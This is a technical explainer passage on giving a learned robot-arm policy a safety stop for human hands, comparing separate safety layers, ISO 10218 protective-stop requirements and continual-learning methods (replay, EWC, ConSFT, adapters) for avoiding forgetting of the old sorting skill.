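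The study gives a clear reason for adding a separate layer: policies trained only on demonstrations within the safety limits still often exceeded them. The researchers set the limits at the most extreme positions and speeds in the training demonstrations, so every demonstration stayed within them. Without a layer, Pi0.5 stayed within the position limits in only 51% of its steps, averaged over four simulated two-armed tasks, and a second policy, Fast-WAM, did so in 23%. The limits were far tighter than real danger would require, so a step outside them was not necessarily hazardous.

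ActSafeGuard gave 100% compliance without harming task performance. Pi0.5's average success rose from 75.25% to 80.25% with position limits, and to 81.5% with speed limits added. Fast-WAM's stayed within about a point of its original 83.25%. Cutting off Pi0.5's outputs at the limits, with no special training, also gave full compliance and about 77% success, so training with the layer helped only modestly on average. The benefit can be much larger on a single task. When the researchers kept the layer but stopped the training signal from passing through the scale factor, success at placing a shoe fell from 98% to 3%, though success at placing a cup fell only from 97% to 95%.

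ActSafeGuard needs limits written as equations. For collisions, it is often easier to write a program that gives a yes-or-no result for whether an arm position is allowed. The same group built a second layer around such a checker, or "oracle", in *Learning Safe Flow-Matching Robot Policies from Binary Feasibility Oracles* (Ma, Jin and colleagues, 2026). The layer tests points along each planned step, finds the first forbidden one, and narrows down the boundary by repeated halving. In training, it also tests pairs of points near the boundary to estimate which way the boundary faces.

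In a simulated task of moving a bottle past another bottle, adding a separate safety layer raised the share of safe steps from 78.25% to 100%. The arm completed the task in 11 of 30 attempts with the layer and 13 of 30 without it. Computing each chunk of actions took 1.3 seconds instead of 0.07, which is far too slow for catching a hand. The checker also got its information about the scene directly from the simulator, which isn't possible on a real robot.

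Both of these layers require fine-tuning the policy, which changes its weights and so loses the main advantage of a separate layer. Neither study set out to test whether the policy kept skills that were missing from the new training data. All three methods from 2026 also act while the policy is producing a chunk of actions, so they can't respond to a hand that arrives during the movement until the next chunk. A fast check just before commands reach the motors is a better design for stopping.

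### Where a layer falls short

A compliance rate of 100% covers only the rules that somebody wrote down. Tölle and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their approach, since nobody can list every hazard of an open-ended task in advance. For example, none of the systematic hazard analysis methods that Woodman and colleagues examined would have identified the hazards of a person whose clothes are wet from rain.

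The robot also has to sense the hazard. A layer that stops the robot when a hand is within reach must measure the distance to the hand. If it does this with a camera and a trained hand detector, the layer depends on a learned model and offers no stronger guarantee than that model does. A light curtain or laser scanner avoids this problem by reacting to anything that enters the zone, but it also stops the robot for a sleeve or a tray.

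When the layer steps in, it also creates a scene that the ball sorter's demonstrations don't contain, with the arm hanging still over the table, a ball in its gripper and a hand in view. The policy may then keep commanding the blocked movement, or behave oddly when the hand withdraws. Woodman and colleagues dealt with this by feeding the active restrictions to the control layer, so that it could switch to another routine, such as driving round an obstacle. A standard VLA receives no such information. At the least, the ball sorter should discard the rest of its old chunk after a stop and compute a new one from a fresh picture.

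A trained behaviour can respond to a combination of cues that nobody could put into a formula, slow down before a hand reaches the danger zone, and resume smoothly. Researchers taught VLAs to hold still on a prohibited task by editing recordings they already had, so Tölle and colleagues overstate the difficulty when they object that a policy would need unsafe demonstrations to learn the difference between safe and unsafe. The more serious objection is that training gives no guarantee. Even training that explicitly penalises unsafe movements only makes them rarer. Later training for another job can also weaken what the policy has learned, but it doesn't change a rule in a separate layer.

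### What ISO 10218 requires of a protective stop

For industrial robots, the international safety standard ISO 10218 limits this choice. Its 2025 edition defines a protective stop as an automatic stop triggered by a protective device, such as a scanner that detects a person. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, this stop is mandatory and must end all the hazardous machine functions that the protective devices are there to control.

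By default, the stop must reach performance level d or safety integrity level 2. These are grades for how dependably a safety function works, and level d is the second highest of five. The default for the emergency stop button is one grade lower. A designer can depart from the defaults, but only after a more comprehensive risk assessment. (IBF Solutions describes the annex with these levels as informative, but the contents list from ISO (2025) marks it as normative, which means that it is binding on anyone who claims to follow the standard.)

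*The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, from the robot-controls maker KEBA, lists three ways to meet the minimum requirements. One is safety integrity level 2 with fewer than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 258 years of continuous operation. Such figures measure faults in safety equipment and aren't directly comparable to a learned policy's errors. Still, a policy's record over 30 or 500 episodes is very weak evidence of performance on that scale. Woodman and colleagues also point out that neural networks are hard to use in a safety analysis because their workings are opaque. In practice, then, a trained stop can supplement an industrial robot's protective stop but can't replace it.

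One method the standard covers, power and force limiting, allows the arm to touch a person as long as the force and pressure stay below set limits. ISO says the safety functions for working next to people can be part of the robot, come from a separate protective device, or combine the two. The standard is for industrial workplaces with restricted public access, so it doesn't cover an arm in a home or a museum.

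Since 7 September 2026, the standard has been harmonised under the EU's Machinery Directive. A manufacturer who follows it can presume that the machine meets the directive's requirements on the points the standard covers.

How the robot stops also affects the task. Universal Robots' *Glossary* lists three stop categories. Category 0 cuts the power immediately, and the arm may leave its path as the joints brake. Category 1 brakes under control and then cuts the power, while category 2 does the same but leaves the power on. Category 2 suits the ball sorter best, because the arm can hold its position and an electric gripper can keep hold of the ball. If the risk assessment requires category 0 or 1, someone should check what the gripper does when it loses power.

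### Choosing a layer, training or both

A separate layer should be the first choice wherever someone can write down the rule and a sensor can detect the hazard early enough. For example, if a person's hand moves at 1 m/s and the sensor, layer and brakes together take 0.3 seconds to stop the arm, the hand travels 30 cm in that time. The protected zone must then extend at least 30 cm beyond the arm's reach, plus a margin for measurement errors. If there isn't room for that, the arm has to move more slowly, brake faster or be harmless on contact.

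Training is the better choice when the hazard depends on context that no available sensor or formula captures. If such a hazard could injure someone, the robot also needs a cruder limit, such as a cap on speed or force, that holds when the policy makes a mistake. If a mistake would only damage a few balls, a trained behaviour that works most of the time may be acceptable without a separate layer.

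Using both a trained safety behaviour and a separate layer makes sense when the layer alone would interrupt the work too often or covers only some of the hazards. The layer should be in place before the safety training starts, particularly if the robot will learn by trial and error. The two should use different sensors where possible. The owner should log every intervention by the layer, because its corrections make the trained policy's failures hard to notice. If interventions increase after an update, the trained behaviour may be fading.

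For the ball sorter, a scanner connected to a protective stop would halt the arm when a hand reached the table, without changing the sorting weights. The owner might still train the policy to slow down and wait when someone is about to reach in, so that the scanner stops the arm less often. That training would bring back the risk of forgetting, but mainly for the sorting skill, since the scanner would still stop the arm if the trained behaviour failed.

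## Training from demonstrations while replaying the old task

Replay is the simplest way to protect the ball sorter's old skill while it learns to stop for hands. The owner mixes stored examples of sorting into the training data for stopping, so the policy trains on both behaviours together. Replay has kept forgetting close to zero on real robot arms. However, it needs recordings of the old task, and two routine data-preparation steps can ruin the result without producing an error message.

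### The procedure in order

1. Record stopping demonstrations. An operator steers the arm through ordinary sorting until a hand comes within reach, then holds the arm still, keeps hold of any ball, and carries on once the hand has gone. The hand should arrive at different moments and from different sides.
2. Store some sorting episodes. An episode is the complete recording of one attempt. The stored ones should cover both colours and every part of the tray.
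3. Set the replay frequency, which is the share of training batches that come from storage. A batch is the handful of examples used in one training step.
4. Train, starting from the weights of the working sorter. Before each step, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below the replay frequency, the batch comes from storage. Otherwise it comes from the stopping demonstrations.
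5. Check both behaviours on copies of the policy saved at several points in the training.

Zhu and colleagues used this way of storing and drawing episodes on real arms. They also lengthened the training so that replay didn't take steps away from the new task:

total steps = steps on the new task / (1 − replay frequency)

With 4,000 steps on the new task and a replay frequency of 0.2, training takes 4,000/0.8 = 5,000 steps, about 1,000 of which use stored episodes.

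Their store has a fixed total size, which the old tasks share equally. If it can hold 20% of one task's 500 episodes, it holds 100 episodes after the first task, 50 from each task after the second, and 20 from each after the fifth. The ball sorter has only one old task, so all 100 episodes would be of sorting. The owner could easily keep more, since Zhu and colleagues' 4,000 recordings take up 35 GB, and 500 sorting episodes of similar size would need less than 5 GB.

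Two precautions for the recordings follow from how imitation works, though no published experiment seems to have tested them for teaching a robot to stop. If the operator takes 0.3 seconds to react and the camera records 30 frames a second, nine frames of each demonstration show a hand in reach and the arm still moving. The policy will learn that delay unless the owner replaces the movements recorded in those frames with commands for no motion. The owner should also record some sorting with no hand in reach during the same session as the stopping demonstrations. If every stopping demonstration comes from a sunny afternoon and all the stored sorting from a dark one, the policy could learn to stop in response to sunlight.

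### Replay in the three-weight controller

Training the three-weight controller on hand scenes alone moved its weights from (1, 0, 0) to (0.5, 0, −0.5), which ruined the sorting. Suppose that a fifth of the scenes in each step now show a clear table, with the original output c as the target. The average slopes become:

slope for w1 = 0.2 × (w1 − 1) + 0.8 × (w1 + w3)

slope for w3 = 0.8 × (w1 + w3)

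Training settles only where both slopes are zero. The slope for w3 is zero when w1 + w3 = 0, and the slope for w1 is then zero only if w1 = 1. So the weights end at (1, 0, −1), the setting that does both jobs. With a step size of 0.1, they get there like this:

| Training steps | w1 | w3 | Output, red ball with hand | Output, red ball without hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.62 | −0.42 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
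| 17 | 0.60 | −0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.81 | −0.78 | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| 500 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Sorting gets worse until around step 17, then improves. By that step the arm has almost learned to stop, but an owner who ended training there would get nearly the worst sorting of the run. A real policy may not follow the same curve, but this is a good reason to test both behaviours at several points during training.

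If half of the scenes are replayed instead of a fifth, w1 falls only to 0.72, but the controller learns to stop more slowly. After ten steps, its output with a hand present is still 0.41, compared with 0.20 when a fifth are replayed. Any replay frequency above zero and below one gives this controller the same final weights. In a real training run of limited length, the frequency affects how well the policy performs each behaviour at the end.

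### Five tasks on real arms

Zhu and colleagues tested replay on π0.5, the VLA called Pi0.5 above, with all of its roughly 2.7 billion weights free to change. These are the final scores, out of 100, on the five single-arm tasks:

| Training | Stack bowls | Hang cup | Press button | Fold towel | Push box | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task after another, no replay | 20 | 0 | 20 | 32 | 85 | 31.4 |
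| One task after another, with replay | 100 | 95 | 100 | 96 | 95 | 97.2 |
| All five tasks together | 97.5 | 95 | 33.3 | 92 | 95 | 82.6 |

BWT was −81.0 without replay and +1.5 with it, so with replay the policy got slightly better at the old tasks, on average, after it had learned them. Results for five two-armed tasks were similar, with a final average of 38.3 without replay and 97.2 with it.

An owner who still has every recording could instead train on all the tasks together, but this did worse than replay with the same total of 24,000 steps. On the single arm, nearly all of the difference comes from the button-pressing task. Without it, the averages are 94.9 for joint training and 96.5 for replay. Replay was ahead on all five two-armed tasks, and the gap was more even across them. The researchers suggest that tasks interfere with each other when a policy learns them all at once, but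 they did not test this separately. For the ball sorter, the comparison is mainly a reason not to assume that retraining on everything is safer.

The size of the store mattered less than one might expect. In the last round of single-arm training, the policy had four old tasks to remember:

| Size of the store | Episodes per old task in the last round | BWT |
|---|---|---|
| No replay | 0 | −81.0 |
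| 0.2% | 1 | −8.95 |
| 2% | 2 | +0.25 |
| 20% | 25 | +1.50 |

Storing one episode per task prevented most of the loss. The difference in results between the two larger stores is too small to mean much, since all the runs used the same random seed.

Replay frequency had a larger effect over the range that the researchers tested. With the 20% store, BWT was −21.1 at a frequency of 0.05, −8.75 at 0.1, +1.50 at 0.2 and +8.68 at 0.5. At 0.5, however, the policy learned new tasks less well. This probably explains part of the high BWT, because a task that is only half learned has room to improve when it is replayed. Zhu and colleagues chose 0.2 as the best balance.

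That value may be too low for stopping, as it was for the two-armed skills in the mixed sequence of ten tasks, where one arm was often idle. With a frequency of 0.3, and two-armed episodes drawn twice as often as one-armed ones, average BWT was −2.7. A value between 0.3 and 0.5 therefore seems a sensible starting point for the ball sorter, but this is inferred from tasks with an idle arm rather than measured on a safety stop.

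### Replay size and pretraining

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* covers a wider range of policies, all in simulation. Despite the title, VLAs trained without replay forgot much of what they had learned. Pi0 had an NBT of 0.70 on the LIBERO suite with varied objects and 0.56 on LIBERO-10, while GR00T N1.5, a VLA from Nvidia, had 0.75 and 0.76. A penalty on changes to important weights made little difference. GR00T's vision encoder and language model were frozen throughout, and only the part that produces movements was trained, so freezing most of a policy is no substitute for replay.

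The resistance appeared once the researchers replayed old data, with half of the training samples coming from storage. They stored single time steps, each with its camera images and movement, in place of whole episodes. The table gives NBT averaged over the suites with varied layouts, objects and goals:

| Policy | 10 stored steps per task | 100 stored steps | 1,000 stored steps |
|---|---|---|---|
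| Pi0 (3 billion weights) | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| GR00T N1.5 (3 billion) | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Small diffusion policy (26 million) | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| Small transformer policy (15 million) | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Small vision-transformer policy (15 million) | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.19 |

A thousand steps are 15 to 20% of a task's data, and ten steps are about 0.2%. The VLAs' advantage was greatest at 100 steps, where they forgot a quarter to a third as much as the small policies. On LIBERO-10, whose tasks have more varied scenes, 100 steps were not enough to prevent forgetting even in the VLAs. NBT was 0.23 for Pi0 and 0.53 for GR00T with 100 steps, and fell to −0.07 and 0.06 with 1,000.

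Training on ten isolated steps helped these policies far less than training on one whole episode helped Zhu and colleagues' arm. An episode recorded at 30 frames a second contains hundreds of steps and shows the whole task. This may explain much of the difference, though the two studies also used different robots and tasks.

To find out what pretraining contributes, the researchers compared three versions of Pi0. One was pretrained on images, text and robot recordings, one was pretrained on images and text only, and one started from random weights. With 1,000 stored steps, all three forgot almost nothing, but the version without pretraining succeeded in only 66% of attempts, compared with 86% for the fully pretrained version and 90% for the one pretrained on images and text only. With fewer stored steps, the pretrained versions forgot less than the one without pretraining.

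Larger policies also seem to forget less. Among versions of Pi0 trained from scratch, the smallest had an NBT of 0.11 and the largest −0.05. An arm that only sorts two colours of ball may well have a small policy with no pretraining, in which case its owner should keep all the sorting episodes.

### Situations missing from the store

More frequent replay cannot make up for a store that leaves out important situations. In *Beyond Expert Replay*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA to put a bowl on a stove, then trained it to put the bowl on a cabinet while replaying only 100 stored frames of the stove task. Before the second round of training, the VLA succeeded at the stove task in 43 of 50 attempts in one run and 39 of 50 in another. Afterwards, when told to put the bowl on the stove, it put the bowl on the cabinet in 47 and 49 of 50 attempts. Doubling the number of replayed frames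 in each training step did not fix this.

Their explanation is based on the loss. Suppose two policies give the same outputs for every training example and differ only on pictures that the training data never pairs with the old instruction. Both have the same loss, so the data does not favour the one that still does the old task. Showing the same frames more often does not change this. The policy may still generalise from the stored frames to the missing ones, but the loss does not measure whether it does. In a direct measurement, the policy's outputs changed 22 and 68 times as much on frames outside the store as on frames inside it, even though all the frames came from the same demonstrations.

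The ball sorter could fail in the same way by halting at a clear table because a ball lies in an unfamiliar corner. Neither a test of stopping nor a sorting test that used only the stored arrangements would reveal this failure.

Chen and colleagues add a frozen copy of the old policy as a teacher. During the new training, they give this teacher current pictures with old instructions and train the new policy to match its outputs. This greatly reduced the number of attempts that ended at the wrong goal. On the ball sorter, the unchanged method would train the arm to keep moving past a hand, because the instruction is still "sort the balls" when a hand is in the picture, and the old policy responds with a sorting movement. The owner would have to restrict the teacher to pictures of a clear table.

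### A fixed scale for movements

The policy does not output centimetres directly. Before training, software converts each movement to a number that usually lies between −1 and 1:

scaled movement = 2 × (movement − low) / (high − low) − 1

Here low and high are the 1st and 99th percentiles of the movements in a set of recordings. If low is −5 cm and high is 5 cm per command in the sorting data, a movement of 5 cm becomes 1 and no movement becomes 0. The software reverses this conversion when the robot is working, so changing low and high changes what the arm does even if the weights stay the same.

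Zhu and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the scale. A follow-up from the same group, Hong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FAN*, gives the final average scores for the same task sequences, all with replay:

| Scale | One-armed tasks | Two-armed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Each task's own scale, in training and testing | 74.2 | 53.0 |
| The first task's scale throughout | 97.2 | 97.2 |
| Each task's own scale in training, the first task's in testing | 51.3 | 17.3 |

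So replay with the wrong scale can lose most of its benefit. Recomputing the scale at every stage from the new and stored data together also did badly, scoring 73.7 and 56.8.

Keeping the first task's scale works only if that task has a wide enough range of motion. When Hong and colleagues changed the order so that pressing a button came first, the one-armed score fell from 97.2 to 45.7. They then recorded eight varied movements before any task training, computed the scale from those, and kept it fixed, which gave 94.4 on the same sequence. A scale 2.5 times as wide lowered the score by about 24 points, because the same small error in the policy's output then produced a larger error in the arm's movement.

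Stopping is an extreme case of a narrow range. If the recordings contain only motionless steps, low and high are both zero, and the software adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The scaled value for "no movement" is then 2 × 0 − 1 = −1. Even if the policy learns this perfectly, a robot that still uses the sorting scale converts −1 to −5 cm, so an arm that should stop for a hand moves left at close to its top speed. If the robot uses the stopping scale for everything instead, it shrinks every sorting movement to almost nothing.

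This calculation follows from the formula, but no published experiment appears to have tested it on stopping data. The ball sorter's owner can fix the problem by keeping the sorting scale for both behaviours, because the sorting data already cover the arm's full range and include zero. The owner should check whether the training software has computed a new scale from the stopping recordings.

### Filters that delete standing still

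Many robot datasets are filtered to remove steps in which the arm doesn't move. *OpenVLA* (2024), which describes a widely used open VLA, documents this for its LIBERO data. The researchers deleted every step with near-zero shift and rotation and no change in the gripper command. They called this crucial because their policy otherwise learned to imitate the idle steps and froze indefinitely during tests. They had seen the same problem with BridgeData V2, a collection of real robot recordings in which every demonstration began with an all-zero movement.

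The filter is common. *VLA-OS* (2025) and *PrimitiveVLA* (2026) follow OpenVLA's cleaning procedure. *A tutorial note on collecting simulated data for vision-language-action models* (2025) recommends the cleaned LIBERO files, which have "no_noops" in their names. The study of Pi0 and GR00T above also used this filtered data, so its replay results come from demonstrations with the idle steps removed.

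Filters on other data can be much stricter. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) describes a filter that removed about a third of all movements. *MemoryVLA* (2025) dropped real-robot frames in which the gripper moved less than 1 cm and turned less than 0.4 radians, which cut the average episode from 575 steps to 84. A pipeline in *From Foundation to Application* (2026) measures how long each episode stays nearly motionless, and it reduced 90,000 hours of recordings to 50,000.

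OpenVLA's filter would delete nearly every frame that teaches the arm to stop, because in a correct stop the arm is still and the gripper unchanged. It would keep the frames from the operator's reaction time, in which a hand is visible and the arm is still moving, so the remaining data would train the robot to keep moving when a hand is visible. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it follows from the filter's rule.

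Switching the filter off entirely would bring back the freezing. The owner should instead delete idle steps when the table is clear and keep them when a hand is within reach, so that the policy can learn to associate standing still with the hand in the image. Just before training, after all other data processing, someone should count the motionless frames that show a hand. A count near zero means that a filter is still removing them.

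A similar workaround can be used after training. The OpenVLA researchers could not retrain RT-2-X, an older policy that often froze, so they had the robot always carry out the policy's second most likely movement. The robot worked much better, but the same change would make an arm that had learned to stop for hands move instead.

### When nobody kept the old episodes

Sometimes the owner has the robot's weights but not the recordings used to train it. If the robot can still do its job, the owner can make new recordings of it working. For example, the ball sorter could sort on a clear table for a day before the safety training begins, and the owner could keep the recordings of successful attempts.

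Govind, Reilly and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in simulation in *World Action Models Enable Continual Imitation Learning with Recurrent Generative Replays*. They measured forgetting as the percentage of a task's original success that the policy loses. On the LIBERO suite with varied objects, forgetting was 3.0% when they replayed the old policy's own attempts, 4.8% when they replayed real demonstrations, and 82.6% without replay. On the suite with varied goals, the corresponding figures were 15.4%, 7.2% and 100%. They consider replaying the policy's own attempts impractical on real robots, because somebody has to set up every old task again. This objection hardly applies to an arm that is still at its sorting table, where the old task is already set up.

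Generated replay is used when the old task is no longer available. It needs a world action model, a policy that predicts future camera pictures as well as movements. Govind and colleagues give the model an old instruction and a picture from the new task. The model predicts some movements and the picture that should follow, then takes that picture as its next input, repeating this until it has generated a complete episode. They then train on these episodes mixed with the new demonstrations.

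This reduced forgetting to 26.1% with varied objects and 44.9% with varied goals. On a real arm with three tasks, forgetting fell from 96.3% to 60.5%, which would still be a poor result for a working robot. The main weakness was that the pictures and movements in the invented episodes did not match. In one test, 83% of these episodes appeared to succeed, but only 42% did when a simulated robot carried out the movements.

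Later methods discard bad episodes before training. *Data-Free Continual Learning for World Action Model with Rectified Generative Replay* has the model generate 40 episodes per task from the instruction alone. A separate image-and-text model cuts each episode where the task is complete, because the policy can't detect completion and keeps moving. The method then simulates the robot's movements, compares them with the motion in the generated images, and keeps the 20 episodes that match best. On LIBERO, this method reached a final average success rate of 92.7%, compared with 94.6% for real replay, 70.4% for unfiltered generated episodes and 12.5% for no replay. A real robot that learned to make five kinds of sandwich completed an average of 89.5% of the steps with this method, 91.8% with real replay and 28.5% with no replay.

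The model has to generate the replay episodes before the new training damages it. After training on one new task without replay, the model in that study kept only 8% of its ability to work out the right movements from real pictures, but it could still produce convincing video.

Storing even a few real frames helps reduce forgetting. *RIFAR* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) stores the first 16 time steps of 20 demonstrations per task and uses the model to generate the rest. With varied goals, forgetting was 7.5%, compared with 46.7% for Govind and colleagues' method. Forgetting was 4.9% with ten complete stored demonstrations, but these take up about four times as many time steps.

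Every task in these experiments has a visible goal and its own instruction, but a ball sorter's stop may have neither. Given a picture with a hand in it and the instruction "sort the balls", the model may generate an episode in which the arm sorts around the hand. And once the arm has learned to stop, a filter that keeps only completed tasks would discard a generated episode in which the arm correctly waits and the balls stay in the tray. Generated replay might therefore preserve the sorting while gradually erasing the stop, so real stopping demonstrations are worth keeping permanently.

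## Protecting the old skill when its data are gone

A company may buy a ball sorter, or download a policy for one, without the recordings that trained it. Developers of large VLAs often keep their training recordings private. Making new recordings of the working arm to replay may be impractical if the old workplace no longer exists or the policy has hundreds of skills.

The owner still has the old weights. Training can keep the weights close to their old values, or freeze them and put the new behaviour in added weights. The owner can also fine-tune without either restriction and then average the old weights with the new ones.

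### A spring on each important weight

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is the best-known way of holding weights in place. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, add a penalty to the loss on the new task:

total loss = new loss + (λ/2) × sum of [importance × (weight − old weight)²]

The sum runs over all the weights, and λ sets how much the old task counts against the new one. The penalty works like a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value, and the spring is stiffer for weights that matter more to the old task. A weight's importance measures how sharply the old task's loss would rise if that weight moved. The training program estimates it from slopes on old examples. (Its technical name is the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix.)

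In the three-weight controller, a weight's importance is the average square of the number it multiplies when the table is clear. The weight w1 multiplies the colour, which is 1 or −1, so its importance is 1. The other two weights multiply zero, so they have no importance and no spring. Since w2 stays at 0, training on hand scenes now minimises

½ × (w1 + w3)² + (λ/2) × (w1 − 1)²

Both parts are zero at (1, 0, −1), the setting that does both jobs. EWC reaches this setting with any λ above zero, without replaying any clear-table scenes during training.

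A plain penalty puts an equal spring on every weight. With a strength of 0.5, the weights settle at (0.6, 0, −0.4). A red ball then travels only 60% of the way to its bin on a clear table, and 20% of the way when a hand is present. So sorting is weaker and the arm still moves near a hand. Other strengths only trade one fault for the other:

| Strength of equal penalty | Weights | Output, red ball without hand | Output, red ball with hand |
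|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 0, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | (0.6, 0, −0.4) | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 2 | (0.75, 0, −0.25) | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 8 | (0.9, 0, −0.1) | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same contrast in a network that learned to read handwritten digits, then the same digits with their pixels shuffled. An equal penalty reduced forgetting but kept the network from learning the new task properly, while EWC let it learn the new task and retain the old one. EWC also let one network learn several Atari games in turn, although that network had a few weights reserved for each game and a separate module to recognise which game it was playing. A 2025 replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues, also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting on digit tasks, with slightly less efficient learning of new ones.

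EWC doesn't replay old data, but it needs some to measure each weight's importance. *RECALL* (2026), which applies EWC to a VLA, computes the importances on a reference dataset. The owner can't use the new recordings instead, because in hand scenes all three weights of the example controller multiply 1 or −1. They would all get an importance of 1, and EWC would become the equal penalty.

A manufacturer could measure the importances before selling the robot and supply them with the weights, which would keep the recordings private. For a policy with three billion weights, at four bytes per number, they would take up 12 GB. That is more than twice the space that 500 sorting episodes would need. (Importances measured on a safety cost could protect the stop in the same way during later training.)

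### EWC on real VLAs

The results on VLAs are poor. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* compares NBT for EWC, replay and plain sequential fine-tuning:

| Policy and LIBERO suite | No protection | EWC | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pi0, varied objects | 0.696 | 0.608 | −0.007 |
| Pi0, LIBERO-10 | 0.562 | 0.543 | −0.070 |
| GR00T, varied objects | 0.752 | 0.766 | 0.004 |
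| GR00T, LIBERO-10 | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.082 |

On the suite with varied objects, EWC also lowered GR00T's average success from 96.4% to 82.6%. The penalty was therefore strong enough to hinder new learning, yet it did not protect the old tasks, so a larger λ probably would not have helped.

The study doesn't establish why EWC failed, but one possible reason is that its formula penalizes changes to each weight separately, while a policy's output depends on many weights acting together. Suppose an output is the sum of 100 weights, each with an importance of 1, and new training raises every weight by 0.01. The output rises by 1, enough to send a ball all the way to a bin when the arm should have stopped. The true loss is ½ × 1² = 0.5, but with λ = 1, the EWC penalty is only 100 × ½ × 0.01² = 0.005, a hundredth of that loss. A VLA has billions of weights, so small changes that add up could do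 great harm with little penalty. The importances are also accurate only close to the old weights, and fine-tuning may move the weights far from those values.

An owner who can collect pictures and movements from the old job to measure importances can usually replay them instead. The evidence so far suggests that replay is a much better use of the data.

### Learning less from difficult examples

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Foundational Capabilities in Flow-Matching VLAs through Conservative SFT*, propose a method that needs no old data at all. Their conservative fine-tuning, or ConSFT, multiplies the loss on each new example by

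exp(−loss / τ)

so an example that the policy gets badly wrong has less influence on the weights. The number τ starts small and grows during training. With the settings in the study, an example with a loss of 0.01 counts for a thousandth of its normal weight at the start and about 95% at the end. By then, the policy has already learned from easier examples, and the hard ones should cause less disruption.

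They fine-tuned three VLAs on a single LIBERO task and then tested them on two suites that they had not trained on again:

| Policy | Old tasks before | Old tasks after plain fine-tuning | Old tasks after ConSFT | New task, plain / ConSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pi0 | 49% | 9% | 34% | 90% / 90% |
| Pi0.5 | 77% | 23% | 43% | 100% / 100% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 89% | 49% | 59% | 70% / 63% |

ConSFT kept much more of the old skills than plain fine-tuning, but every policy still lost at least 15 points. In the same study, replay preserved only 18% success on Pi0's old tasks, which seems inconsistent with the near-zero forgetting other researchers got from replay. The replayed examples came from the pretraining datasets as a whole, so few of them may have resembled the tested tasks. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that ConSFT beats replay of well-chosen examples.

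The study's test on a real arm is unusually close to the ball sorter, because the old skill was putting chosen objects into containers. The researchers then trained Pi0.5 to move test tubes between racks until it succeeded 70% of the time. After plain fine-tuning, the arm could generally still find the old objects, but its gripper closed too high, at the height that suits a tall tube. Success on the old skill was about 20 percentage points higher with ConSFT than with plain fine-tuning.

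The benefit is less certain when the new behaviour is a stop. In the three-weight controller, red and blue balls with a hand present have the same loss at every step. ConSFT shrinks the updates from both by the same factor, so the weights take smaller steps along the same path and still end at (0.5, 0, −0.5). Zhang and colleagues prove that their method limits the damage from each step, but many small steps can do as much damage as a few large ones. The method can protect the old skill only by treating some examples differently from others, and stopping examples may all be difficult in the same way, since the old policy moves in every one. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that the method slows the learning of unfamiliar movements.

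They tested another data-free method, which keeps a frozen copy of the old policy and penalises the new one for giving different outputs on the new pictures. With this method, Pi0's success on old tasks fell to 5%, lower than with no protection. The penalty would also work against the ball sorter's stop, like the frozen teacher in the replay experiments. In the three-weight controller, a penalty of strength 0.5 would make the arm still carry the ball a third of the way to its bin when a hand was present.

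### New weights for the new behaviour

If training never changes the old weights, it can't damage what they do on their own. Progressive networks, which Rusu and colleagues introduced in 2016, keep the old weights fixed and add a new network for each task. Each new network can use the features of the earlier ones. The drawback is that the policy grows with every task.

PackNet, which Mallya and Lazebnik published in 2018, fits multiple tasks into one network. After each task, it freezes the most important weights and frees the rest for the next task. If it freezes a quarter of the free weights each time, only about 7.5% of the network is left for the tenth task.

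Römer, Zhang and colleagues, in *CLARE*, compare PackNet with their own method, which adds small modules called adapters to a frozen policy. An adapter squeezes a layer's features down to a short list of numbers and expands them again, and the policy adds the result to the layer's normal output. Training on a new task changes only the new adapters. The researchers pretrained a policy of about 200 million weights on 90 LIBERO tasks, then taught it ten more in sequence. Each entry gives the average success just after learning, then NBT in percentage points:

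| Method | LIBERO-10 | Varied goals | Varied layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 76.1 / 74.7 | 94.1 / 95.3 | 94.7 / 94.6 |
| PackNet | 37.2 / 41.3 | 60.3 / 67.0 | 54.7 / 60.3 |
| Replay | 76.6 / 22.7 | 94.4 / 25.1 | 92.7 / 20.9 |
| CLARE | 75.0 / 1.9 | 89.7 / 0.3 | 88.0 / 0.9 |

NBT leaves out the last task, so it can exceed the average success. CLARE forgot almost nothing and learned new tasks nearly as well as plain fine-tuning. It also learned 40 tasks in a row without forgetting. On a real arm that learned five tasks, final success averaged 64%, compared with 40% for replay, though each task had only ten attempts. The adapters and their selectors add about 2% to the policy's memory use per task and less than 3 milliseconds to each computation.

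CLARE's lead over replay may be smaller with larger policies. Replay prevented nearly all forgetting in Pi0 and GR00T, which have about 15 times as many weights as the policy in these tests.

Freezing the original weights is not enough to protect the old skill, because added weights that act on every input can spoil it just as changed weights can. Römer and colleagues also trained a LoRA for each task and then merged it into the policy. The merged policy forgot almost as much as one trained by plain fine-tuning, with an NBT of 72 to 91 points. Hu and colleagues found that LoRA does much better when combined with reinforcement learning. In the three-weight controller, if we freeze the original weights (1, 0, 0) and train an added set on hand scenes, the added set becomes (−0.5, 0, −0.5). With both sets active, the total is (0.5, 0, −0.5), the same weights that ordinary training produces. If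 the added set is active only when a hand is present, the controller performs both behaviours perfectly.

### What switches the safety weights on

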